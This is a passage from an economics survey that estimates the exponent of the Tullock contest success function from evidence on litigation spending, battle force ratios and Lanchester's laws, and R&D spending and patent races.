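r = ln(factor by which the odds rose) / ln(factor by which spending rose)

Suppose a lawyer raises a side's chance of winning from 50% to 70%, so its odds rise from 1 to 2.33. If hiring the lawyer tripled the side's spending, r is about 0.77. But r would be 2.1 if spending rose by only 50%, and 0.37 if it rose tenfold.

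Anderson and Heaton's preferred estimate implies that having a public defender in Philadelphia multiplied the odds of avoiding a murder conviction by about 1.56. Appointed lawyers got a flat fee of $1,333 for preparing a case that ended before trial, or $2,000 for one that went to trial, plus up to $400 for each further day in court. Public defenders worked in pairs, with help from investigators, but Anderson and Heaton lacked the data to calculate the cost per case. If this defense cost twice as much as an appointed lawyer, r would be about 0.64, and if it cost twenty times as much, about 0.15. Even a twentyfold difference is conceivable, since lawyers cost about $42,000 per case in federal murder prosecutions where the death penalty was possible but the government had not authorized it. The flat fee also gave appointed lawyers no financial reason to prepare, so paying them more under the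 same rules might not have had the same effect.

The New Jersey cases are harder to fit to the ratio form, because a side without a lawyer spent nothing on one. The ratio form implies, as Hirshleifer complained, that such a side loses every case against an opponent who hired a lawyer. But employers without lawyers won 19% of their cases against unions that had them, and unions without lawyers won 29% against employers that had them. When neither side spends anything, the formula gives zero divided by zero, so theorists usually add a rule that each side wins half the time. That rule would be badly wrong for custody disputes, where mothers won 75% of the time when neither parent had a lawyer.

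Union officials without a lawyer still gather wage data and argue their case, so the spending ratio should include the value of that work. Nobody measured that value, so the table shows r under different guesses about it. The table uses the legal fees that Ashenfelter and colleagues report, about $5,000 for a union and up to $15,000 for an employer.

| Value of a side's own work | r implied by the union's lawyer | r implied by the employer's lawyer |
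|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| $1,000 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| $5,000 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| $15,000 | 3.8 | 1.8 |

The range is too wide to be useful, and all of it comes from one unmeasured number. Election studies have a similar weakness, since their estimates depend on the few thousand dollars that researchers add to every candidate's budget. Yu's formula gives each side a head start, so it would not predict that parties without lawyers lose every case, but someone would still have to estimate the size of the head start.

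Comparing the cases in which both sides had lawyers with those in which neither did may be more informative. If employers paid three times as much as unions, and the work each side did itself was small and about equal, hiring lawyers on both sides should have helped employers considerably. But employers won 41% of the time when neither side had a lawyer and only 45% when both did, which implies an r of about 0.15, plus or minus about 0.5. Perhaps having a lawyer matters much more than how much the lawyer costs. However, $15,000 was the upper end of what employers paid, and if they typically paid much less, this estimate of r is too low.

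### Investors against governments

International arbitration provides rare data on what both sides spend. In these cases a foreign investor claims compensation from a government, usually under a treaty. Aceris Law's *Assessing and Forecasting Costs in Investment Arbitration* (2022) summarizes a book by the legal scholar Susan Franck. Investors' lawyers charged about twice as much in cases that the investor won, and only about half as much as the government's lawyers in cases that the government won. Governments' spending had no clear connection with the result.

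These averages can't be turned into r, which requires the share of cases won at each spending ratio, and they are also hard to interpret. If spending helped win cases, a government's spending should help it too. An investor with a strong claim has good reason to spend more, which could explain the pattern even if the spending achieved little. Lawyers' experience may also matter. Franck and Wylie (2015) found that investors with experienced lawyers were more likely to win damages, and according to Aceris Law such lawyers cost investors about three times as much. But investors with better claims may also find it easier to hire experienced lawyers.

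### The cases that reach trial

Better records of legal spending would not remove the selection bias that settlements cause. George Priest and Benjamin Klein explained in 1984 why some disputes settle and others go to trial. Suppose that a claim is worth $100,000 and a trial would cost each side $20,000. A plaintiff who expects to win 95% of the time will accept any settlement above $75,000, and a defendant who puts the plaintiff's chance at 85% will pay up to $105,000, so they can easily agree. If the plaintiff expects 75% and the defendant 30%, the plaintiff wants at least $55,000 and the defendant will pay at most $50,000, so they go to court. In general, they go to trial when

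P_p − P_d > (C_p + C_d) / J

where P_p and P_d are the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of the plaintiff's chance, C_p and C_d are their trial costs, and J is the value of the claim.

The two sides are most likely to disagree widely about their chances in close cases. When the evidence is overwhelming, both can misjudge it somewhat and still agree on who would win, but in a close case the same misjudgment can make each side think it will probably win. Cases that go to trial should therefore be close, and if the parties' errors are small and their stakes equal, plaintiffs should win about half of them.

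This kind of selection can hide the effect of money completely. Suppose r is 1 and some plaintiffs can outspend their opponents four to one. With evenly balanced evidence, they would win 80% of the time, so most of those cases settle. The cases that reach trial are mainly those in which the evidence favors the defendant by about four to one, so the plaintiffs win about half of them. A regression on the verdicts would then put r near zero, even though the plaintiffs' money got them larger settlements.

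The prediction that plaintiffs win half of all trials is much less robust than the idea that close cases are the ones that go to court. One reason is that defendants often know things plaintiffs don't. A hospital that knows it was careless will accept a settlement that a careful one would refuse, so plaintiffs face mostly careful hospitals at trial and lose more than half the time. Steven Shavell showed in 1996 that, with private information of this kind, plaintiffs could win any share of trials.

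Models also differ in how they define a strong case. Lee and Klerman (2016) point out that Priest and Klein treat merit as a number, and the plaintiff wins whenever it exceeds the legal standard. Two sides that knew the merit exactly would therefore also know the verdict. In a rival model by Hylton and Lin, merit is itself a probability, so the verdict can be uncertain even when both sides know the merit exactly. Gelbach (2016), in *The Reduced Form of Litigation Models and the Plaintiff's Win Rate*, describes such selection models by what the two sides believe, how often plaintiffs with given beliefs would win, and which beliefs lead to a trial. Because the win rate at trial depends on all three, it is not enough on its own to infer any one of them.

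Lera and colleagues report that tests of the theory generally support selection but not a uniform 50% win rate. The New Jersey employers won 39% of their cases overall, and 45% when both sides had lawyers. Overconfidence may be part of the reason. Litigants and their lawyers tend to overrate their own cases, so even a lopsided dispute can end up in court.

Lera and colleagues found that settlements were most common at intermediate levels of predictability. If predictable cases tend to settle, settlements should have been most common where the outcome was easiest to forecast. A likely explanation is that the most predictable cases end without bargaining. American state courts handle huge numbers of routine claims by companies against individuals who have no lawyer, and a company that is certain to win has little reason to offer a discount. In a sample of all judgments, these cases could bias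 an estimate of r upward, because the richer side would have won many of them even with a much smaller budget.

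## War: force ratios and battle outcomes

Historians usually know who won a battle and roughly how many soldiers each side had, which is more than court records reveal about lawsuits. Hwang used two sets of battle records to estimate r, the exponent on the number of troops. The estimate was 0.70 (standard error 0.12) for 315 European battles and 3.42 (standard error 0.68) for 188 observations from the Second World War. If two armies differed only in size, one with twice as many troops would win 62% of the time when r is 0.70 and 91% of the time when r is 3.42.

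These figures measure different things, so comparing them doesn't establish that war became far more decisive over three centuries. The first compares numbers of soldiers, while the second compares "combat power", a score that also accounts for weapons, terrain and, in some versions, troop quality.

### Troop numbers in early modern Europe

Hwang took the European battles from Bodart's 1908 catalogue. The dissertation calls them seventeenth-century battles, although more than a third come from the War of the Spanish Succession, which began in 1701. The average army had about 21,000 soldiers and the largest had 260,000. The regression included separate constants for particular armies and wars.

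The catalogue names a winner and a loser for every battle, but a regression needs a "first side" that sometimes wins and sometimes loses. Hwang chose the first side in each battle at random. When Hwang instead entered every battle twice, once from each side, and adjusted the standard error for the repetition, r was 0.80. The random draws therefore changed the estimate, but by no more than the margin of error.

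Hwang also used these battles to test the ratio form against the difference form, with the general function that includes both:

ln(odds) = c + κ · (x^(1−ρ) − y^(1−ρ)) / (1 − ρ)

Here x and y are the two armies' sizes, and c covers other advantages. If ρ is 0, the formula is the difference form. As ρ approaches 1, the fraction approaches ln(x / y), which gives the ratio form with r equal to κ. The estimate of ρ was 1.13, with a standard error of 0.22, which is consistent with the ratio form but not the difference form. The recorded wins and losses are about 300,000 times as probable under the best-fitting ratio form as under the best-fitting difference form.

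A ρ above 1 would mean that the same force ratio has less effect on the outcome in bigger battles. Hwang's estimates imply an exponent of about 0.96 when each army has 1,000 soldiers, 0.65 when each has 21,000, and 0.54 when each has 100,000. This is the opposite of Hwang's suggestion that a two-to-one advantage might help thousands of fighters more than it helps a pair. The standard error is too large to rule out a ρ slightly below 1, so the question remains open.

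Data from online games avoid the errors in historical head counts. In 19,229 battles in a virtual world in January 2011, a rule based on the relative difference between the two forces predicted the winner better than the Tullock formula. Both depend on the armies' relative size.

### What "combat power" includes

The Second World War figures come from Trevor Dupuy, a retired US Army colonel who tried to turn military history into a quantitative theory of combat. The Dupuy Institute's *Scoring Weapons And Aggregation In Trevor Dupuy's Combat Models* (2018) describes three steps in calculating his combat power ratio. The analyst scores each type of weapon, adds up the scores for the whole force, and adjusts the total for the situation. Dupuy listed 73 variables. They include weather, season, air superiority, mobility and surprise, according to Lawrence's *Combat Power vs Combat Power*.

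The basic formula is

P = S · V · CEV

where S is the strength of the force, V covers the terrain and other circumstances, and CEV is the "combat effectiveness value", which stands for leadership, morale and other human factors. Dupuy had no independent measure of those factors. According to Geldenhuys and Botha, in *A Note on Dupuy's QJM and New Square Law*, he defined the CEV as the ratio of the two sides' actual results divided by the ratio of their theoretical combat power. An army that did better than its weapons and position predicted therefore had good troops, by definition.

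The Battle of Talana in 1899, the first major battle of the Boer War, illustrates the calculation. The Boers held strong positions on two hills. An analysis by Wagner and Erasmus gave them a strength of 8,056 and a situational factor of 1.58, for a theoretical combat power of 12,691. The British had a combat power of 24,271, or 1.91 times as much. They drove the Boers off the hills but suffered more than twice as many casualties. Dupuy's scoring of missions, ground and losses gives the British 7.16 and the Boers 3.00, a ratio of 2.39. Dividing this by the combat power ratio of 1.91 gives a British combat effectiveness value (CEV) of 1.25.

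Multiplying the theoretical ratio of 1.91 by a CEV of 1.25 gives 2.39 again, so the adjusted combat power ratio is the result of the battle. If an analyst calculated every battle's CEV this way, the side with more combat power would always have the better result, and a regression would put no upper limit on r.

Dupuy's practice was less circular than his definition. Geldenhuys and Botha say he seems to have estimated CEVs or reused values from similar battles. If he gave the Germans the same CEV advantage over the Allies in every engagement, that would not bias Hwang's estimate, because Hwang's regression has a constant for the difference between German and Allied forces. Values chosen battle by battle would bias the estimate upward, as would generous scores for circumstances such as surprise. It is unclear which values went into the ratios Hwang used.

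The estimate of 3.42 is also less precise than it looks. The smallest combat power ratio in the data, 0.1326, is the reciprocal of the largest, 7.54, and the median is exactly 1. This suggests that the data list each engagement twice, once from each side. If so, the data cover only 94 engagements, and the standard error should be about 0.96 instead of 0.68.

Suppose combat power rises in proportion to numbers. If r is 3.42, adding 1,000 soldiers to one of two equal forces of 14,000, the average strength in Dupuy's battles, raises its chance of winning from 50% to about 56%. If r is 0.70, adding 1,000 soldiers to one of two equal armies of 21,000 raises its chance of winning from 50% to 50.8%.

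### Soldiers alone, in later wars

If the high exponent for the Second World War came only from the richer measure of strength, it should disappear when strength is measured only by the number of soldiers. The Dupuy Institute, which maintains Dupuy's databases, has published attackers' success rates at different troop ratios. It did not estimate r, but a logit regression on the midpoints of its troop-ratio categories gives rough values.

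| Battles | Number | r for troop numbers | Standard error | Chance of winning at 2:1, if otherwise equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly field battles, 1600–1900 | 243 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 53% |
| American Civil War | 49 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 76% |
| Division-level engagements, 1904–1991 | 653 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 65% |
| Western Europe, 1944 | 116 | 3.5 to 5 | at least 1.4 | 92% to 97% |

The first row also includes the Civil War battles, and the third includes the 1944 engagements. In both cases, r is much higher for the smaller group than for the larger collection, probably because the armies in the smaller group were more alike. Most Civil War officers on both sides had trained at the same academy, and their armies used the same muskets and tactics. The Dupuy Institute describes the forces in Western Europe in 1944 as roughly equal in competence. Where armies differ a lot in quality, those differences decide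 many battles and hide part of the effect of numbers.

The fighting between German and Soviet divisions around Kharkov and Kursk in 1943 shows how large differences in quality can be. German attackers with 1.2 to 1.9 times as many soldiers as the defenders succeeded in 16 of 17 engagements, while Soviet attackers with 1.2 to 1.65 times as many succeeded in about half of 11. The Dupuy Institute concludes that German divisions were two or three times as good as their opponents. If being twice as good was equivalent to having twice as many soldiers, these success rates imply an r of about 2 for German divisions that were twice as good and about 1.25 for divisions that were three times as good.

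Hwang's 3.42 may therefore reflect the similarity of the armies as much as the way Dupuy measured their strength. But the 1944 figure is very uncertain. The top of its range depends on five attacks in which the attacker had no real advantage in numbers, all of which failed. The institute's tables may also define success differently. The 1944 table counts failed attacks, while the 1904–1991 table counts attackers' wins and leaves out draws, including some in which the attacker gained ground.

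Attackers choose when to attack, which probably lowers the estimates of how much numbers matter, especially for 1600–1900. In battles from that period, outnumbered attackers won 54% of the time, almost as often as attackers with a small advantage in numbers. The Dupuy Institute suggests that many of the outnumbered sides attacked because they had better troops or a better position.

In the Dupuy Institute's data for 1904 to 1991, attackers with 3 to 3.5 times as many soldiers as the defender won 69% of the time, and those with 2.5 to 3 times as many won 83% of the time. These figures contradict a 2014 US Army manual, which states that defenders have historically had more than a 50% chance of defeating an attacker about three times as strong. The manual's rule is closest to correct for the Civil War, when attackers needed a little more than twice as many soldiers for an even chance of winning.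 The ratio needed for an even chance depends on both the defender's built-in advantage and r, so neither can be estimated from that ratio alone.

### Leadership, morale and hindsight

Researchers can also account for differences in quality by scoring them and including the scores in the regression. Dupuy's historians rated the two sides in each battle on leadership, morale, logistics and several other qualities. Rotte and Schmidt (2002), in *On the Production of Victory*, used these data for battles between 1600 and 1973 to estimate how much each quality adds to an attacker's chance of winning. Jia and Skaperdas report the results.

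| Advantage | Gain in the attacker's chance of winning, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Better leadership | 45 |
| Higher morale | 27 |
| Better intelligence | 26 |
| Better logistics | 20 |
| Surprise | 14 |
| One more unit of the force ratio, such as 3:1 instead of 2:1 | 5 |

Better training and better technology had no clear effect. Rotte and Schmidt conclude that superior numbers remained crucial throughout the period, despite recent writers' attention to technology.

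The estimated effect of numbers looks small partly because it is measured per unit of the force ratio. The average attacker in these data outnumbered the defender by 2.16 to 1, so adding one to the ratio raises it by less than half. If attackers won about half of their battles, r is roughly 0.0516 × 2.16 / 0.25, or 0.45. That is lower than Hwang's estimate for early modern Europe, although the margins of error probably overlap.

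At an r of 0.45, an army would have to multiply its numbers by at least 75 to gain the 45 percentage points that better leadership seems to add. Some commanders may have made that much difference, but it is more likely that hindsight raised the historians' leadership scores for the winners. If so, the regression attributes to leadership some victories that were due to numbers, and its estimate of r is too low.

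Dan Reiter and Allan Stam, two political scientists who used the same collection in 1998, argued that this bias was mild because few scores were strongly related to victory. Rotte and Schmidt's results weaken that argument. Five of the eight qualities in their regression have statistically significant effects, and leadership has the strongest statistical support of any variable, ahead of the force ratio.

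Reiter and Stam studied whether democracies fight better and found that armies from more democratic states scored higher for initiative and leadership, but not for morale, logistics, intelligence or technology. If democracies won more often, hindsight could have raised their leadership scores, but it should also have raised their morale scores, and apparently it did not. Casualties offer a test that doesn't depend on opinions of the generals. In multilateral wars between 1816 and 1990, democracies had no advantage in the ratio of losses inflicted to losses suffered.

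Troop counts leave out much of what a modern army pays for. Jia and Skaperdas note that the battle data often lack figures for artillery, tanks and air support. A count that ignores tanks is a poor proxy for an army's resources in 1944, and using it would make the estimate of r too low. Weapons and tactics also changed greatly over the period. Rotte and Schmidt divide the years since 1600 into seven periods of military technology, and a single exponent estimated from all seven is an average that may fit none of them well.

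### Lanchester's laws

Long before economists wrote about contest success functions, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed equations for how two armies destroy each other. In his best-known version, from 1916, every soldier can aim at any enemy. Each side's losses then depend on how many enemies are shooting:

dx/dt = −b · y

dy/dt = −a · x

Here x and y are the numbers of soldiers still fighting, and a and b measure how quickly a soldier on each side puts enemies out of action. Dividing the first equation by the second and integrating shows that a · x² − b · y² stays constant throughout the battle. The first army wins a fight to the finish if a · x² is greater than b · y² at the start. Under this rule, called the square law, an army with half as many soldiers as its enemy needs soldiers who are four times as effective to be evenly matched.

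Lanchester's linear law applies when soldiers fire into an area without seeing their targets. They hit more enemies when the area holds more of them, so each side's losses depend on the product of the two force sizes, x and y. If a and b are the effectiveness of each side's soldiers, a · x − b · y stays constant, and a side with half as many soldiers can match its enemy if its soldiers are twice as effective.

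If 2,000 soldiers fight 1,000 equally effective enemies until one side is wiped out, the larger army has about 1,730 survivors under the square law and 1,000 under the linear law. Concentrating forces is therefore much more valuable under the square law.

In both versions of Lanchester's theory the stronger army always wins, so r is infinite, not 2 as the word "square" might suggest. Hirshleifer treated the theory this way, but Hwang points out that doing so can be misleading, because the equations approximate a process that involves chance. The approximation is good when the armies are large and unevenly matched.

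In a random version of the square law, soldiers fall one at a time, and the probability that a side suffers the next loss is proportional to the number of enemies it faces. For two armies of about N soldiers each, the exponent r is then roughly 2√N, which is 20 for armies of 100 and about 240 for armies of 15,000. Exponents measured from real battles are far lower. Most of the luck in war must therefore affect whole armies at once, as fog, panic or a misunderstood order can, so it does not average out in a larger army.

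Attempts to fit Lanchester's laws to records of losses have had mixed results. Hwang cites two studies, by Engel in 1954 and Samz in 1972, that verified the theory with data from the Battle of Iwo Jima. For the Battle of Kursk, which has 15 days of daily figures, the linear law seems to fit best. All versions of the laws fit considerably better when the data include only the units that were fighting. Geldenhuys and Botha write that serious doubts remain about whether the equations apply to real battles.

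Geldenhuys and Botha reject Dupuy's "new square law". Dupuy derived it from a line through 11 campaigns in one publication and 15 in another, and the line was identical even though the data differed. Geldenhuys and Botha also object to adding infantry, tanks and artillery into one number, because the total reflects how much damage a force can do but not how easily an enemy can destroy it.

Rules in military simulations have not done much better. One model from the research organization RAND assumes that an attacker who outnumbers the defender three to one loses three times as many soldiers, so that both lose the same share of their forces. The Dupuy Institute found one battle close to this pattern among 243 from before 1900, and one among 628 from the twentieth century.

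Even a good model of losses would not be enough to estimate r, because armies usually withdraw before they are destroyed, either when their position becomes hopeless or when their commander loses the will to fight. At Talana the British took the hills but lost more men than the Boers, so a model based only on attrition would have predicted a Boer victory.

### From battles to wars

Governments increase military budgets to win wars, and an exponent estimated from battles may be a poor guide to who wins them. If the side that won most of the battles won the war, and luck in one battle were independent of luck in the next, an r of 0.7 for a single battle would become about 4.5 for a war of 64 battles, which is how many Hwang's data include for the Thirty Years' War. But a beaten army starts the next battle with fewer soldiers, and one decisive defeat can end a war that was going well. A losing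 side may also raise new armies or find new allies.

Estimating r directly from wars is hard because there have been so few. *State Capacity and Military Conflict* (Gennaioli and Voth, 2015) reproduces a count of European wars by the scholar Charles Tilly: 34 in the sixteenth century, 29 in the seventeenth, 17 in the eighteenth, 20 in the nineteenth and 15 in the twentieth. Even if one side had exactly twice the other's resources in all 115 wars, nothing else differed, and r was 1, the standard error of the estimate would be almost 0.3. The wars also cover a period in which weapons changed from pikes to nuclear weapons.

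Political scientists usually measure national power with an index from the Correlates of War project. The index averages a country's shares of world population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy use, soldiers and military spending. In *Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (2019), Robert Carroll and Brenton Kenkel found that the ratio of two countries' scores was barely better than guessing at predicting how militarized disputes between them would end. A more flexible model of the same underlying data predicted the outcomes about ten times as well.

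Resources may matter more in war than this result suggests. Many disputes end without a winner, and a weak country that expects to lose can give way before a dispute begins. The index is also a crude proxy for the forces that two countries can bring to a particular place. The same data predicted outcomes much better in a different form, so the weak result is partly due to using the ratio. Still, an estimate of r from that ratio alone would be close to zero.

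In *Military Power* (2004), the political scientist Stephen Biddle argues that a key determinant of who wins modern wars is "force employment", which is how armies use their forces, including their tactics and doctrine. In Hwang's summary, greater numbers can be almost irrelevant, depending on the two sides' methods. If better methods only multiplied an army's strength, they would change its built-in advantage but not the exponent r. Biddle's claim seems to imply that r also depends on how the armies fight. The high exponents for well-matched armies in the Civil War and in 1944 are consistent with that, but unrecorded differences in quality would produce the same pattern.

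In a long war, resources can outweigh skill. Hartley, Posen and colleagues (1991) observe in *Forecasting Relative Combat Effectiveness* that the German army consistently won battles while outnumbered in both world wars, but Germany lost both wars because it lacked resources or because its enemies had so many more soldiers. On this account, national resources did more to decide the two wars than troop numbers did to decide individual battles.

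Resources may also improve the quality of troops. Hartley and colleagues compared Dupuy's effectiveness values for Germany and three of its opponents with national statistics that ranged from electricity production to the number of pigs. Measures of industrialization were most closely related to effectiveness. If so, a rich country could field both a larger army and a better one, and a regression on troop numbers would miss the gain in quality. But the evidence is thin. The comparison covered only three pairs of opponents in each of two wars, so with many statistics to choose from, some would fit well by chance. Dupuy also inferred the effectiveness values from the results of the battles.

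Estimating r is even harder for civil wars, because rebels do not publish their budgets. Jia and Skaperdas mention a proposal by the economists Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler to use casualties as a proxy for the resources spent on a civil war. But a side can suffer heavy casualties because it committed many soldiers or because it was losing, so casualties are a doubtful input for estimating r. Hwang adds that the data depend heavily on how researchers define a civil war.

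Recent work on military spending has looked more at whether wars happen than at who wins them. Benmelech and Monteiro find that higher spending reduces conflict, especially internal conflict in ethnically divided societies, but that even sharp increases bring only modest gains in deterrence. A low r could explain this, because extra weapons would then barely change an opponent's chance of winning. It is equally possible that opponents arm themselves in response, or that many would fight whatever their chances.

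## Research and development: spending, patents and races

In research and development (R&D), r is hard to estimate because the data leave out the losers. Companies report what they spend on research, and a patent names the firm that made a discovery first, but nobody keeps a list of the other firms that were working on the same problem. Economists can partly work around this by measuring how quickly firms make discoveries and using that to calculate who would win a race.

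### From discovery rates to r

Suppose that a firm spending x solves a problem at the rate a · x^μ, meaning that its chance of success in any short period is a · x^μ times the length of the period. A rival spending y solves it at the rate a · y^μ. Whenever the discovery comes, the odds that the first firm made it are the ratio of the two rates:

odds = (a · x^μ) / (a · y^μ) = (x / y)^μ

p = x^μ / (x^μ + y^μ)

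The second line is the Tullock formula, with r equal to μ. If μ is 0.5, a firm that spends twice as much as its rival makes discoveries 41% faster and wins the race 59% of the time.

This result depends on the strong assumptions that the firms search independently, neither can copy the other, only the first to succeed gets anything, and past research has no effect on the chance of success today. It also assumes that the firms have equal skill, but that is easy to relax, because a more skilled firm has a larger a, which gives it a built-in advantage and leaves r unchanged. Jia and colleagues describe a 2003 proof by the economists Baye and Hoppe that a race of this kind gives firms the same incentives as a Tullock contest if μ is no more than 1, the prize is not too large and firms hardly discount the future.

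The derivation is useful because researchers can use it to estimate μ from patent records, without knowing who lost each race. If a firm that spends x on R&D makes an average of a · x^μ discoveries a year, and each discovery leads to a patent, then spending 1% more yields about μ% more patents. A regression of log patents on log R&D spending therefore has a slope of μ.

Patent counts are likely to overstate r for a race to a single discovery, because firms with bigger budgets also work on more problems. Suppose that μ is 0.5 and a firm doubles its budget, using the money to run 41% more projects and to spend 41% more on each. It gets 68% more patents, which suggests an exponent of 0.75, although r in each race is still 0.5.

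### Experiments as lottery tickets

Some contests reward the best product rather than the first. In Baye and Hoppe's model of such a contest, each firm chooses how many experiments to run in parallel, and each experiment produces a design of random quality. The firm with the best design takes the market. If one firm runs 20 experiments and its rival runs 10, each of the 30 designs is equally likely to be the best, so the first firm wins two times in three. When effort is measured by the number of experiments, r is exactly 1, however widely the designs vary in quality.

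When spending is measured in dollars, r depends on how much extra experiments cost. If a firm runs its cheapest experiments first, and the number it can run grows as spending to the power 0.7, r is 0.7. A fixed cost raises r. Suppose that a firm must spend $1 million on a laboratory before it can run any experiments, and that all experiments then cost the same. A firm with $3 million can run twice as many as a firm with $2 million, so it wins 67% of the time with 1.5 times the budget, which implies an r of 1.7. When both budgets are much larger, the cost of the laboratory hardly matters and r falls towards 1. An r estimated from small firms with budgets near the fixed cost would therefore be too high for large firms.

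Money can also make each experiment better. Suppose that a design's quality is the firm's skill times a random factor with the long-tailed distribution behind the Tullock formula, and that k measures how tightly the random factor clusters. If the firms run n and m experiments and have skills s and t, the first firm's odds are

odds = (n / m) · (s / t)^k

When k is 10, luck varies little, and a firm with 10% more skill wins 72% of the time against a rival that runs the same number of experiments, a larger gain than it would get from doubling its experiments. When k is 1, luck varies a great deal, and the same advantage in skill gives the firm only a 52% chance. So r can be well above 1 in a contest for the best product if bigger budgets buy better researchers or equipment as well as more experiments.

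### What patent counts show

*Econometric Models for Count Data with an Application to the Patents-R&D Relationship* (Hausman, Hall and Griliches, 1984) analyzed the R&D and patents of 128 firms from 1968 to 1974. It extended the Poisson model, in which patents arrive at random at a rate that depends on R&D. The race above has the same process, so the coefficient on log R&D estimates μ.

The size of that coefficient depends on the comparison researchers make. Comparing different firms usually gives an elasticity close to 1, while following the same firms over time usually gives one between about 0.3 and 0.6. A firm that outspends its rival two to one would win a race 67% of the time by the first estimate, but only 55% to 60% by the second.

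Comparisons between firms probably put the figure too high. *Who Does R&D and Who Patents?* (1982) finds that R&D rises almost in proportion to sales among about 2,600 American manufacturers. A firm with twice the R&D is therefore usually about twice as big, and may also have more patent lawyers. When Hausman and colleagues controlled for firms' book value and whether they belonged to a science-based industry, most of the positive correlation between R&D intensity and propensity to patent disappeared. *Is There a Lag?* (Hall, Griliches and Hausman, 1984) used a larger sample over fewer years and found wide, long-lasting differences in firms' patenting policies.

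Comparisons over time remove these lasting differences, but probably underestimate the effect of R&D. Most firms change their R&D budgets slowly, so there is little real variation from year to year, and accounting errors make up a larger share of the measured changes. The comparisons may also miss some patents that arrive later. Hall and colleagues found that most of the effect of R&D came within about a year, but their sample provided little evidence about longer delays. Peeters and Szymanski faced the same dilemma with the wages of soccer clubs.

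Hausman and colleagues also found that firms were getting fewer patents from their more recent R&D. If research becomes harder for everyone, a falls and r stays the same, because both firms in a race slow down equally. But they describe a trend in the relationship between patents and R&D, so μ itself may have been falling.

### Counting patents by value

Many patents are worth very little, so researchers often weight them by the number of later patents that cite them. Weighting can raise or lower the estimated elasticity with respect to R&D spending. Suppose that doubling R&D brings 40% more patents and makes the average patent 20% more valuable. The elasticity is 0.49 for the number of patents and 0.75 for their total value. If large firms file many trivial patents to block competitors, weighting by value will lower the estimate instead.

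Neither figure is exactly r. The count is closer to r when firms race for one discovery that is worth the same whoever makes it. The weighted total also includes the quality of each firm's discoveries, so it is more relevant to a contest for the best product.

Patents can even move in the opposite direction from research. Lee (2017), in *Measuring Innovation with Patents when Patenting is Strategic*, models a firm that first decides whether to invent something and then whether to patent it. In this model, as the threat of competition grows, patenting generally rises and then falls, while innovative effort falls and then rises. Lee argues that the average quality of a firm's patents is a better measure of innovation in such cases. Using patents to measure innovation is most likely to bias estimates of r when the researcher compares industries or periods with different amounts of competition.

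### What happens when research becomes cheaper

Firms with promising ideas tend to spend more on research, so even a perfect count of discoveries could overstate the effect of money. A British tax rule provides a way around this problem. Companies below a certain size received more generous tax relief on their R&D, and the government changed the size limit. Firms just below and just above the new limit should have had similar prospects but different R&D costs. According to the American Economic Association, the firms just below filed roughly 5% more patents than those just above.

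Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues (2023), in *Do Tax Incentives Increase Firm Innovation?*, express the result in terms of the user cost of R&D, which is what a pound of research costs the firm after tax relief. They can rule out that a 1% cut in this cost raises patenting by less than 2%. An earlier version, *Do Tax Incentives for Research Increase Firm Innovation?*, reports that a 1% cut raises R&D spending by about 2.6%. If the tax relief affected patents only through R&D, dividing the first number by the second gives the elasticity of patents with respect to R&D:

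μ ≥ 2 / 2.6 ≈ 0.77

At that value, a firm with twice its rival's budget would win at least 63% of the time.

This bound is rough because the 2.6 has a margin of error. If R&D actually responded by 4%, the bound would be 0.5. Firms may also have relabeled ordinary spending as research to get the relief, which would make the response of R&D look larger than it was and the bound too low.

The effects behind the bound were also largest among firms that had trouble raising money, which presumably had good projects they could not afford. A large company that has already funded its best ideas would get less from an extra pound. The tax evidence is therefore good reason to think that μ is not close to zero for small firms, but it is weaker evidence about contests among very large ones.

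The effect of research funding can depend on how the funder allocates it. *Opening Up Military Innovation* uses a similar comparison around a cutoff to study two kinds of US military research award to small companies. In "Open" competitions, companies proposed their own ideas, and winning led to more patents and more venture capital. Winning a "Conventional" award had no effect on either, but it raised a company's chances of winning more Conventional awards. The study gives only the direction of the effect on patents, but it suggests that no single μ describes military research spending.

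### Who wins drug patents

To estimate r directly from races, a researcher has to identify the competitors. Schroth and Szalay tried to do this in *Cash Breeds Success* for American drug patents from 1975 to 1999. They chose drugs because patents matter more there than in most industries, and because the race for a patent ends before clinical trials start. Once a firm holds the patent, rivals can no longer contest the drug.

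In their model, wealth matters because investors cannot check how hard a firm's researchers work, which makes research funded with outside money more expensive. A firm with more cash of its own therefore does more research, makes discoveries faster and is more likely to win. The model uses the same kind of discovery rate as the derivation above.

Firms often file several patents for one invention, so Schroth and Szalay treated all the patents that a firm filed in the same week, and received in the same week, as the prize of one race. They then picked 14 likely contestants for each race. Four were the firms whose earlier patents the new ones built on most heavily. The other ten had won drug patents in the same five-year period and, judging by their resources and record, had the best chances of winning the race. The winner was always among the 14.

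A regression then estimated each firm's chance of winning from its cash, total assets and earlier patents. With cash and assets in logs, this is the Tullock formula for many rivals, and the slope on each of these two resources is its exponent. Schroth and Szalay separately estimated how R&D responds to each resource, and the last two columns of the table show each exponent divided by that response.

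| Patents, 1995–99 | Exponent for cash | Exponent for assets | r for R&D implied by cash | r for R&D implied by assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least-cited quarter | 0.11 | 1.59 | 0.2 | 4.3 |
| Second quarter | 0.36 | 0.95 | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| Third quarter | 0.64 | 1.15 | 1.1 | 4.9 |
| Most-cited quarter | 0.63 | 1.50 | 0.5 | 5.4 |

The exponent of 0.63 for cash in the most-cited quarter has a standard error of 0.08. In a race among 14 equal firms, each has a 7% chance of winning. If one doubled its cash, its chance would rise to about 11%, or to about 25% if it also doubled its assets.

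If wealth helped only by paying for R&D, the last two columns would agree. They differ by a factor of 2 in one row and by more than 10 in others, so large assets must bring other advantages, such as better laboratories or bigger patent departments. The figures implied by cash are more believable, because a firm can more easily redirect cash to research than other assets. But they are still rough, because the R&D data cover all of a firm's research spending rather than its spending on one race, and the exponents are unstable. For the most-cited patents, the exponent for cash was 0.40 in the early 1980s but 0.17 in the five years before.

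Firms may also have more cash because their research is good. Schroth and Szalay predicted each firm's cash from its finances two and three years earlier and its rivals' characteristics, which rules out a direct effect of the new patent. But excellent scientists could still have made a firm both rich and successful all along. The choice of contestants creates a bias in the other direction. A poor firm with little track record enters the data only when it wins, which makes poor firms look more successful than they are.

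Many of the smallest firms are also missing. Only 22.5% of the prizes went to companies that the researchers could match to published accounts, and the winners of the other prizes had much less patenting experience. Cases where poor firms beat rich ones would lower the estimate of r, so leaving them out could inflate it considerably.

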